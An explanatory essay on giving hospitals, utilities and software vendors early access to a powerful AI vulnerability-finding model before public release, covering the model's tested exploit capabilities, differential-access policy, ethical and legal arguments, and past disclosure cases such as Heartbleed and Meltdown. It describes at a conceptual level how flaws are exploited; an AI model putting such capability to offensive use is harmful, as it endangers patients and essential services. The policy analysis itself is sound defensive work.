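# Early access for critical-infrastructure operators before a powerful AI model is released

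## What is a pre-release patching window?

A pre-release patching window is the time between defenders getting access to a powerful AI model, or to the software flaws it has found, and the model's public release. Some recent models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that releasing them without warning would put essential services at risk. The window gives defenders time to repair their systems first. These defenders include critical-infrastructure operators, which run hospitals, water utilities, power grids and banks, and vendors, the firms and volunteer projects that write the software or build the devices that operators use. Operators face the attacks but usually depend on vendors to write the repairs.

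### One flaw in a hospital's software

Suppose a hospital runs a program that sends prescriptions from its pharmacy to the drug pumps on its wards. The pump manufacturer wrote the program twelve years ago and forgot to make it check the length of incoming messages. Anyone who can reach the program over the network can take control of it by sending an overlong message, and can then change a dose.

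The missing check is a vulnerability, which *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a system's security policy. The guide is from CERT/CC, an American centre that mediates between the people who find flaws and the firms that must fix them. To cause harm through a vulnerability, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using it. In this case, the exploit is an overlong message whose excess data contains commands for the program to run. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here by adding the check.

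Ideally, a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor reproduces the fault, ranks it against the other reports in its queue, and writes and tests a patch. Then both tell the public. This process is called coordinated disclosure, and it has a deadline so that the vendor cannot delay indefinitely. The deadline is usually 90 days, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if the vendor finishes early. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, uses the same timetable. Patching a drug pump takes particular care because the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, makes the manufacturer responsible for validating every software change, including security fixes, though the FDA does not usually need to review those fixes itself.

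A patch protects a system only once it is installed, so the hospital is still exposed when the patch comes out. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes the remaining work. The hospital has to obtain the patch, confirm that it is genuine, test it, find an hour when the wards can spare the pumps, install it, restart the system and check that the patch took effect. It should keep checking afterwards, because restoring a backup can bring back the old version.

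Installing a patch immediately gives attackers less time, but a hospital that does so may discover while treating patients that the patch breaks something. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. A faulty patch can do even more harm in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and hospital devices. Souppaya and Scarfone note that when human safety depends on a machine, the manufacturer may require long testing and certification before customers update it, and a customer who updates without waiting may lose the warranty.

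An attacker can get ahead of the defenders at almost any point in this example. If criminals find the missing check before the researcher does, the hospital faces a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before a patch exists. Usage varies. Anthropic applies the term to any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whether or not an attacker has found it, while IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from an American think tank, reserves it for flaws that attackers exploit before there is a patch. Information about the flaw can also leak while the vendor is working. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties get involved and more time passes, and that someone else could also find the flaw independently.

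Publishing a patch creates a further danger, because attackers can compare the old program with the patched one, see the new length check, and work out what the old version lacked. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and consider known but unpatched flaws more dangerous in some ways than secret ones. A hospital that needs a month to install the patch is exposed to attackers who have learned of the flaw this way until it finishes.

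### What a general AI model changes

Coordinated disclosure was designed for a time when finding flaws was slow, skilled work. Each report concerned one flaw and the vendor, or few vendors, who could fix it. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that small organisations were also protected because there were few capable attackers, so an obscure program in a provincial hospital could go unexamined for years.

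Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows what happens when the scarcity ends. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, pointed each at a different file, and had another copy judge whether the resulting reports were real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, as well as several dozen other findings. Such a search could easily find a twelve-year-old missing length check. Across all the software they examined, the researchers counted thousands of vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. At the time of the announcement, maintainers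 had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

Attackers can use the same skill. Mythos Preview's ability to break into computers came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy; Anthropic did not train it specifically for this. In one test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, the company's previous model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way into a system and had a complete exploit by morning. It also built an elaborate exploit from a published Linux flaw and its patch in under a day, for less than $2,000.

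Releasing a model therefore differs from disclosing a flaw. A researcher who keeps a flaw quiet for 90 days withholds one fact that the vendor already knows, while a developer who holds back a model withholds a tool for finding thousands of flaws, most of them still unknown to any vendor. Attackers and defenders get that tool on the same day, but defenders have more work to do. An attacker needs only one flaw that gives access to one worthwhile target, whereas defenders have to find the flaw, write the patch, test it and install it at every site.

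How much a release helps attackers depends on the model's safeguards, since a developer can train it to refuse hacking requests or put filters around it. In May 2026 Anthropic judged that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for models of this class. A patching window is a short-term measure, so it is compatible with the view that language models will eventually become a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect this outcome because it is what happened with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but they are now a standard defensive tool. In the long run, the researchers expect developers to use language models to catch flaws before they ship code. In the short term, they say, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly.

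### Four kinds of early help

People often conflate four things when they discuss "early access": advance notice that a model is coming, early access to the model itself, early delivery of its findings or patches, and government testing before release. What a hospital can do with each varies a good deal.

Advance notice may be little more than a date and a description of what the model can do. Ee and Kraprayoon report that the US Treasury gave the financial sector something close to this when it urged major banks to test their systems before any public release of Mythos Preview. A hospital that has only a warning can still list the software it runs, install the patches it has put off, require a second proof of identity at login, and separate the pumps from the office network. It can also reserve staff and maintenance hours for the weeks after the release. Anthropic recommends basic measures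 like these because they help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. But the hospital cannot fix the missing length check, because nobody has told it or the vendor about the flaw.

Early access lets defenders use the model itself, and it is most useful to the vendor, who has the source code and can fix the flaws the model finds. The hospital could use the model to look for badly configured servers on its own network. It could even examine the vendor's program without the source code, since Carlini and colleagues found flaws in closed-source software by having Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the finished product. But if the hospital found the missing check, it would have to report the flaw and wait for the vendor to fix it, isolating the program as well as it could in the meantime. It would also need people able to supervise the model. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt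 that a regulated hospital or utility can use a new capability immediately, because it needs time to learn how to trust the capability and adopt it without disrupting services.

A hospital with two people in its IT department would probably gain more from receiving findings or patches early, with someone else running the model. Anthropic has done this for open-source software, scanning more than 1,000 projects and reporting flaws to their maintainers. A finding alone lets the hospital isolate the pharmacy program or switch it off, while a patch lets it remove the flaw and keep using the program. Neither requires any skill with AI. The drawback is that a patch stops being secret as soon as it is sent to thousands of hospitals, which then have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Until the model is released, though, most attackers have weaker tools.

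Government testing gives operators the least direct help. Officials or their specialists measure what a model can do, and the results may lead them or the developer to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks. According to IAPS, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and the evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. The model at first failed a separate simulation of operational technology, but by late May Anthropic was citing the institute as reporting that it had solved both. Such results give a hospital's security chief some idea of which systems to worry about, but the tests do not repair those systems.

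Strictly speaking, only early access and early delivery create a patching window, because only they give defenders the model or its findings. Advance notice can make the window more productive, and testing can help decide whether a model needs one.

### From staged release to differential access

Holding back a language model for safety goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, to allow time to study misuse. A May 2025 paper developed more fully the idea of using the delay to strengthen defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon write that they and their co-authors coined the term "differential access" in that paper to mean shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

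Ee, Kraprayoon and their co-authors argued that AI developers decided how widely to offer a capability by asking how criminals might misuse it, and rarely asked which defenders could safely use it. They said that withholding the capability from everyone would stop defenders but not a capable state, which could steal a model, build its own, or use an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) slightly less advanced than the leading models. They called the resulting exposure an "offensive overhang".

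The paper proposed that access should narrow as capability rises. Developers would promote low-risk tools to everyone. They would manage access to more dangerous ones through identity checks, monitoring and different permissions for different users. They would deny access to the most dangerous by default, either reserving them for a handful of defenders or running them in-house and sharing only the results. To choose among defenders, a developer would consider both how much damage an organisation's failure would do and how well it could use the tool and keep it secure. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux project rank high on both counts. Many infrastructure operators are critical but poorly prepared, with decades-old equipment, strict rules about altering it and few staff who know AI. The paper therefore advised developers to also consider the equipment makers and security contractors who serve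 them.

The paper suggested the patching window as a single example of the common rules AI developers might agree on for early access. Major software developers could have a standard 90 days to use a new model to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. The paper proposed coordinated disclosure as the template and gave no separate calculation for the 90 days. The figure fits this purpose only loosely, because in ordinary disclosure the vendor spends the 90 days repairing a flaw it already knows about, whereas here it would also have to find the flaws, possibly hundreds of them. The 90 days were also meant for software developers, so in the pharmacy example they could run out after the pump maker had finished a patch but before the hospital had installed it.

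The paper describes other difficulties. Restricting tools breaks with security research's long tradition of openness, may widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, and turns the organisations that receive them into targets for anyone who wants the model. A year later, Ee and Kraprayoon added that delay holds up a model's benefits and makes a developer's claims about it harder to check. They still thought the time gained was worthwhile, comparing it to what other researchers call an adaptation buffer, the interval between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its general spread. They worried that developers had adopted the restrictive half of differential access and neglected the other half, getting usable tools to hospitals and utilities.

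In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model first to large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Two months later, Executive Order 14409 made early access for selected outside organisations part of US government policy.

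## Why protect people who never agreed to the risk?

Executive Order 14409 mentions rural hospitals by name. Consider a patient in one of them. She has no dealings with the AI developer and may never have heard of its model, yet the model's release could make it more likely that criminals shut down the hospital's computers while she is there. The argument that the developer owes people like her a patching window has four premises and a conclusion:

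1. Releasing a model with strong hacking skills before defenders have patched makes attacks on essential services more likely, and those attacks injure people who are not the developer's customers.
2. These people have not consented to the added risk, cannot opt out of it, and often gain little from an earlier release.
3. The developer can reduce the risk cheaply by helping defenders first and waiting.
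4. Anyone who puts others at serious risk without their consent should take precautions that cost little compared with the harm they prevent.
5. The developer should therefore provide a patching window.

### How cyberattacks harm patients

The best evidence of harm to outsiders concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched attacks on American hospitals to the claims those hospitals filed with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17–24 per cent, and took up to three weeks to recover. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38 per cent.

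Neprash and colleagues estimated 1.27 extra deaths per 100 patients who were in hospital when an attack hit, against an average of 3.74. They compared these patients with others who had arrived at the same hospitals in the previous five weeks and left before the attack. Because patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, the researchers made the same comparison, for the same dates, at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that had escaped attack, and subtracted that gap from the first. When they instead used hospitals that criminals attacked later as the comparison group, the estimate was 1.40. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered both estimates slightly and made them less certain.

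The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Its main comparison found a rise of only 0.77 deaths per 100 patients, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Perhaps some of the patients who died during attacks would have died within weeks anyway, or perhaps the broader measure was too noisy to show an effect. The data cover only older and disabled people with one form of Medicare, so they don't directly show the effect on children or most working adults.

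Other studies give mixed evidence on how hospital cyberattacks affect patients. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected English hospitals fell by about 6 per cent during the 2017 attack, which was over within a day, but found no rise in deaths. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found reports of interrupted radiotherapy, chemotherapy doses that doctors had to reconstruct from memory, and failed fetal monitors. Most of the studies were descriptive accounts, which can show that a kind of harm happens but not how often. The reviewers suspect that the published record understates the harm, because staff normally report accidents through the systems that an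 attack disables.

A ransomware attack on one hospital can also harm patients at others nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a neighbouring health system. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 per cent, the median wait went from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left before seeing a clinician more than doubled. Stroke patients still got their scans as quickly as before. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of people with a cardiac arrest outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among neighbouring hospitals' patients as a whole, but that average could easily hide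 a harm confined to cardiac arrests.

Rural patients have fewer hospitals to turn to during an attack. According to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?*, the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health gives median travel times of over 30 minutes for rural hospitals and under 10 minutes for urban ones. It is reasonable to expect more deaths as a result, but the mortality study is not enough to confirm this, because only about 7 per cent of its attacked hospitals were critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote.

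The argument depends heavily on how many attacks an AI release adds, which none of these studies measures. Straw and colleagues report an estimate of 69–76 Medicare deaths from ransomware over the six years, or about one a month. At that rate, a release that increased attacks by a tenth for a year would have caused roughly one extra Medicare death. That is a serious harm, but it would not justify an expensive delay by itself. The true figure could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out other patients, countries and services, and because one flaw in widely used software could expose hundreds of hospitals at once. An early-access window would also prevent only some attacks. McGlave and colleagues note that ransomware gangs typically get in through deceptive emails or known flaws in common software, and patching does little about the emails.

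### When is it wrong to put someone at risk?

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Smith (2024) uses this case in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* to separate risk from harm, drawing on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks". The stranger suffered no injury or fear, but it seems clear that the man violated his rights. A bystander could justifiably have used force to stop him, and no amount of amusement could have justified the act. If people have a right not to be put at risk by others, the patient could object to a reckless release even if no attacker ever reached her hospital.

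One objection to a right against having risks imposed on you is that every useful activity puts somebody at risk. Smith's example is making toast, which carries a minute chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, thinks this objection probably defeats any such right unless someone can say how large a risk has to be before it counts. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, agrees that a right against all risk would drastically restrict freedom, but holds that a rights-based ethics cannot treat imposed risks as insignificant. AI developers could fairly point out that browsers, search engines and programming manuals also help criminals, and nobody expects their publishers to delay a release while hospitals prepare.

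A threshold looks like the natural solution, with only high risks violating rights. Smith gives an example from the philosopher David McCarthy that shows what goes wrong. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, dumping in the river violates nobody's rights, although the probability that it harms at least one person is

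1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000,

or nearly two in three. Releasing a model resembles using the river. The added risk to any one patient is tiny, so a developer that looked only at individuals could always conclude that it was wronging no one.

McCarthy prefers to say that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Smith replies that this makes rights too weak, if a wish for toast can outweigh them. McCarthy also suggests, following Thomson, that playing Russian roulette on someone is worse than making toast because the gunman intends to impose the risk. That distinction would help developers, who do not intend attacks on hospitals. But Smith imagines someone who agrees to play roulette on a stranger, with a very small chance that the gun fires, because a third party has offered him toast to do it. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but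 that hardly makes his conduct better. Likewise, a developer cannot excuse a careless release by saying that it only wanted to sell a product.

Smith proposes considering how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable. A harm is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A toaster fire does, such as faulty wiring, but a loaded gun going off when someone pulls the trigger does not. An attack on a hospital soon after a model is released without strong safeguards looks more like the gunshot, since criminals already attack hospitals regularly and would be using the model for something it does well. If the model had strong safeguards, an attack would call for a special explanation, because someone would have had to defeat them.

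The main weakness of the roulette analogy is that the gunman does everything himself, whereas here a criminal has to choose to attack. The criminal bears most of the blame for a death. But a landlord who hands out copies of his tenants' keys bears some responsibility for the burglaries that follow, particularly if he knew that burglars were asking for them. The developer's share of the blame depends on how foreseeable the misuse was and how much the model contributed to it, and tests before release can provide evidence on both.

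### Who agreed, and who gains?

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from a provisional right not to be exposed to risk. The paper argues that a risk is still acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them also gets to drive. This test allows ordinary activities that carry small risks to others, because it doesn't require anyone to consent to each separate risk, but it does require that the people exposed get something in return.

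The patient may well be among those who benefit from the release as well as those it puts at risk. A better model could help researchers find drugs, help the pump manufacturer write safer software and help the hospital defend itself. But a patching window only postpones these benefits, and most patients probably lose very little if the model is released in May instead of March. The delay can matter more for a hospital outside the early-access programme, which has to wait for a defensive tool along with everyone else. If criminals already have a comparable model, the delay harms that hospital while giving it very little protection.

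Asking patients for their consent is impractical, since nobody knows in advance which of them an attack would hurt. Nozick (1974) discusses this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asks why a society should not let people infringe one another's rights whenever they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer is that people fear some infringements even when they expect to be fully compensated. Someone who knows that a stranger may break his arm next month will worry despite the promise of payment, whereas he need not worry if the stranger may only take his car. Most of the people who worry will never become victims, so nobody will compensate them. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that cause this kind of fear instead of only requiring compensation. Where consent is impossible or very expensive to get, he is more willing to allow acts that people do not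 fear, provided that victims are compensated, though he denies that a small gain in efficiency is enough to justify them.

A hospital shutdown is more like the broken arm than the borrowed car, which favours prevention over compensation. Nozick adds that people may not fear a harm if its probability is low enough. This helps the developers' case, since few patients worry about the next model release. But he also observes that many acts, each too unlikely to cause harm to worry anyone, can together create a risk that people reasonably fear, even though no single person is responsible for it. Several companies releasing several models a year would create this kind of combined risk. Nozick says that banning every such act would be too strict, and that some central body has to decide which ones to allow. This supports a common rule on patching windows, since a developer judging only its own release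 would tend to find the risk acceptable.

Nozick also thought that a prohibition on risky conduct could be morally necessary and still require compensation for those it restricts, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains. On this view, a government that forced a developer to delay a release for a year might owe it compensation. The developer would seem to have a weaker claim if it lost only a few weeks of sales, especially if it could still sell its previous model.

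Critics are right that an early-access window does not supply the missing consent. A hospital that receives notice, or even signs up as a partner, has no authority to accept a risk of death on its patients' behalf, and the patients are usually not told. But the argument for the window rests only on the claim that a developer acting without consent has a stronger duty to be careful. A window in which nobody patches anything therefore does nothing for the patient, however widely the developer announced it.

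### The cheapest precaution

Economists reach a similar conclusion without mentioning rights. An external cost is one that falls on people outside a transaction, as smoke from a factory falls on its neighbours. A developer will tend to release a model too soon if it earns revenue from an early release while hospitals and patients bear part of the damage. The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that bargaining between the affected parties would produce an efficient outcome if it cost nothing to arrange. Patients could in principle pay the developer to wait, but millions of people who cannot tell whether they will be harmed cannot realistically negotiate such a deal.

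The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When criminals attack a hospital, they are usually beyond the law's reach, and the patients can do almost nothing to prevent the attack. Hospitals and vendors can each do part of the work, but only the developer can decide when the model comes out, and it can search for flaws on behalf of thousands of organisations at once. The developer can therefore avoid the risk that comes from timing most cheaply, though the hospital or its vendor is often better placed when a patch has been available for a year.

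American courts have a rough formula for how much care is enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L.

If a precaution lowers the probability of harm without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose, with invented figures, that six weeks of patching would cut the chance of a $10 billion outage from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The benefit is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million, so the developer should wait if waiting costs less than that.

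The original argument's use of "cheaply" depends on the burden in the formula being small, but that burden includes the developer's lost revenue, defenders' work, and whatever millions of users lose by keeping the old model a little longer. Nobody has good figures for the probabilities. The test could easily justify a short window for an unusually dangerous model but not a long one for every minor upgrade.

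The law also imposes a limited duty to warn. In 1969 a psychiatric patient in California told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, but nobody told Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. Four years later, *Thompson v. County of Alameda* concerned a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so within a day of his release. The same court found no duty to warn the neighbourhood.

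Hospital patients look more like the children in the second case, because nobody can name the victims beforehand. But the hospitals are easy to identify, and American law on prescription drugs suggests that warning them could be enough. Drug makers can usually meet their duty by warning the doctor, who can act on the information better than the patient can. A developer could argue by analogy that it should warn operators and vendors. The analogy works only if they can act on the warning, and a hospital given nothing else can do so only in part. The duty to warn therefore supports advance notice more clearly than it supports a full patching window.

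### Could developers pay for the harm instead?

Liability would let a developer release a model whenever it liked, provided it paid for the damage. The advantages are that no official would have to set the length of the early-access period, victims would get money, and a developer that knew its model was dangerous would have a reason to wait, strengthen its safeguards or pay for patches. The European Union has moved partly in this direction for ordinary software. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and does not reduce the maker's liability merely because a third party, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage. But under such a rule, a pump manufacturer whose software has a security flaw is easier to hold liable than the developer of the model that found the flaw.

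Proving the claim would be hard. If deaths rise by 34–38 per cent during an attack, the attack accounts for about a quarter of the deaths among affected patients. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused a particular death, so these statistics alone would not be enough, and the family would need evidence about the patient's care. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit of this kind against an Alabama hospital that lost its computers for eight days in 2019. The suit alleged that staff missed signs of distress in a baby's heartbeat because the attack had obscured the monitoring, and that the baby later died of the resulting brain damage. Straw and colleagues report that the case ended in a settlement. To hold an AI developer responsible, a family would also have to show that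 the attackers used its model, which attackers have good reason to hide, and that the attack would have failed without it.

Compensation may also be more than a company can pay. Nozick asks how someone who promises compensation can know that he will have enough money, and notes that some injuries cannot be compensated. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil addresses the first problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the conduct also risked a disaster too large to compensate. He also proposes that developers be required to carry insurance and be held strictly liable, which means liable even if they took reasonable care. These measures could make developers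 more cautious before a release, but the patient would still depend on how accurately each company, or its insurer, had estimated the danger.

The prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to make the patching window useful. But liability and the window can also interfere with each other. Once a hospital has received early notice, the developer's lawyers can argue that it had its chance to patch and failed. That would shift both the work and the blame to an organisation that may have two people in its IT department. Being warned does create some responsibility, and a hospital that ignores a simple, tested patch for months deserves criticism. But sending a list of flaws to someone who cannot repair them is not much of a precaution. The help has to reach whoever can write the patch, and leave the hospital enough time to install it.

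## What happened when operators were warned early of ordinary software flaws?

Long before AI could find serious software flaws, the people who found them privately warned a few defenders. Four well-known cases and a Japanese scheme show who got these warnings, how long the flaws stayed secret and how much the head start helped. Most warnings went to technology companies, while hospitals, utilities and banks usually learned of the flaw on the same day as the attackers.

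### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use to find one another. A DNS server that doesn't have an address queries another server and accepts the first reply with a matching identification number. An attacker can send it a stream of forged replies, each with a different guess. If one guess is right, as Schneier explains in *The DNS Vulnerability*, the server stores a false address and directs its users to the attacker's machine, where they may enter their bank details.

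Older versions of this attack gave the attacker few chances, because the server soon stored the true answer and stopped sending queries. In early 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could get around this by requesting one non-existent name after another at the bank's domain. Each request made the server send a new query, and the attacker could put a false address for the whole domain in the forged replies.

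Many vendors' DNS software had the same weakness, so a patch from one vendor could have exposed the others' customers. According to *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study from CERT/CC's parent organisation, a small number of interested parties received the first private notices of the flaw on 19 March. They discussed the details and a proposed solution at a closed meeting on 31 March. On 8 July, 111 days after the first notices, many of the largest vendors released patches together. Sophos' *Dan Kaminsky Strikes Again With DNS Vulnerability* says the industry had never really managed this before, and credits the internet engineer Paul Vixie and US-CERT, the American government's cyber response team, with helping to organise it. Most of the organisations that ran DNS servers had no part in the talks and learned of the flaw that day.

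Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference on 6 August, giving operators 29 days to install the patch. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public, but they largely ignored the request, as Edge (2008) reported for the Linux news site LWN. On 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess that was close but incomplete. The security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed in conference calls, then posted the missing details, possibly by accident. It quickly removed the post, but a news reader had already saved a copy, according to *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008).

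Attack code was public two days later, and reports of possible first attacks followed on 28 July, according to a timeline by CircleID (2008). The flaw had stayed secret for 111 days while vendors wrote the patch, but for only 13 days after they released it. An operator who installed the patch within two weeks was still ahead of the published attack code. For slower operators, the leak removed more than half of the patching time Kaminsky had intended. The patch made servers send their questions from unpredictable ports, or numbered channels, which gave attackers a second number to guess, but a persistent attacker could sometimes still succeed.

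### Heartbleed and the people who knew someone

Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, was a missing length check much like the one in the pharmacy example. It was in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the web. Anyone could send a server a short message, claim it was long, and ask the server to repeat it. The server would fill the rest of its reply with up to 64 kilobytes from its own memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

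bennyboy64, in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, summarises a reconstruction by the Sydney Morning Herald. Google found the flaw on or before 21 March and told the OpenSSL project on 1 April. On 3 April the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently. The flaw had been in the software for about two years, yet two teams discovered it within two weeks of each other.

News of the flaw then spread through personal connections. Google patched its own systems. Red Hat, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, heard on 6 April through its contacts at OpenSSL and emailed other distributors early the next day. Those that replied got a few hours' notice. At CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many companies' websites, an engineer learned of it from a friend who would explain it only over an encrypted channel and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to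 thevergetoday's *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret*.

Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* lists some of the organisations that were not warned about the bug before it was made public, including Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, the network equipment makers Cisco and Juniper, and CERT Australia, a national cyber response team. A hospital that used affected Cisco or Juniper equipment therefore depended on a vendor that could start working on a fix only when attackers also knew about the flaw.

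OpenSSL planned to publish on 9 April but did so on the evening of 7 April, as a Debian Linux developer noted in a timeline on the oss-sec mailing list (2014). The developer guessed that a report from Finland's national cybersecurity centre had alarmed OpenSSL. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the Finnish warning had forced the disclosure. OpenSSL didn't know who had told the centre, so it had to assume that news of the flaw was spreading.

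A post archived by Openwall (2014) called Google's decision to patch its own systems first "completely understandable". Google could protect a very large number of people by doing so, and telling CloudFlare protected the customers whose traffic it handled. Google's 11-day delay in telling OpenSSL is harder to defend, because it left the only people who could fix the flaw for everyone else with less than a week. Nobody seems to have asked which organisations would cause the most harm if attackers breached them. The Debian developer attributed early knowledge of the flaw to closeness to Google, OpenSSL or Red Hat.

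### Seven months of silence about Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of computer processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will need next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves small traces that a hostile program can use to infer other programs' secrets. The flaws affected most of the world's computers, and fixing them required chip makers, operating-system makers and cloud companies to work together.

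Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used products, told the main chip makers about flaws in their processors in June 2017. It normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes. SecurityWeek, citing the companies' replies to Congress, reported that Project Zero extended this deadline considerably after consulting the vendors, because the repairs were complex. The flaws stayed secret for about seven months, until the companies disclosed them on 3 January 2018, earlier than planned and a day after a report in The Register, a British technology news site.

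Seven months was long enough for the largest companies to do much of the work. But none of the companies that replied had told US-CERT or CERT/CC, which learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel had reportedly told a group of customers, including Chinese companies, before telling the American government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Senator John Thune, who chaired a hearing on the flaws in July 2018, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government in advance, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018).

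Intel said it had not warned the US government because hackers had not yet exploited the flaws, according to techyes' *Intel meltdown spectre no us goverment warning*. That is a poor reason for not warning defenders, since a warning is most useful before attacks begin. A better argument is that every extra recipient could leak the information, and a government might want to use the flaws for spying. But Intel had already accepted the risk of leaks by telling its customers, and the senators worried that its choice of customers had let the Chinese government find out before the US government.

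Because of this omission, CERT/CC had no time to study the problem and so at first advised people to replace the affected processors, which hardly any hospital or utility could do. The flaws were difficult to exploit and no large wave of attacks followed, so the main harm to operators was probably confusion and rushed work. A flaw that criminals could use more easily might do more harm.

Thune told reporters that the failures of notification were "a big mistake", according to CyberScoop. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes a letter that he and Representative Greg Walden then sent to CERT/CC about the danger of late notice to "companies that need to test patches extensively before applying them". Many infrastructure operators need to do this kind of testing. If an operator needs a month to test a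 patch and first sees it on the day of the announcement, its systems remain unpatched for that month, even if its vendor had seven months to prepare.

### Microsoft's notices to security firms

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given makers of security products, such as virus scanners and firewalls, details of flaws a day or more before Microsoft publishes the patches. The companies use the details to write rules that recognise an attack. This can help a hospital that receives no notice itself, because its security software can update automatically and block an attack while the IT staff are still testing the patch.

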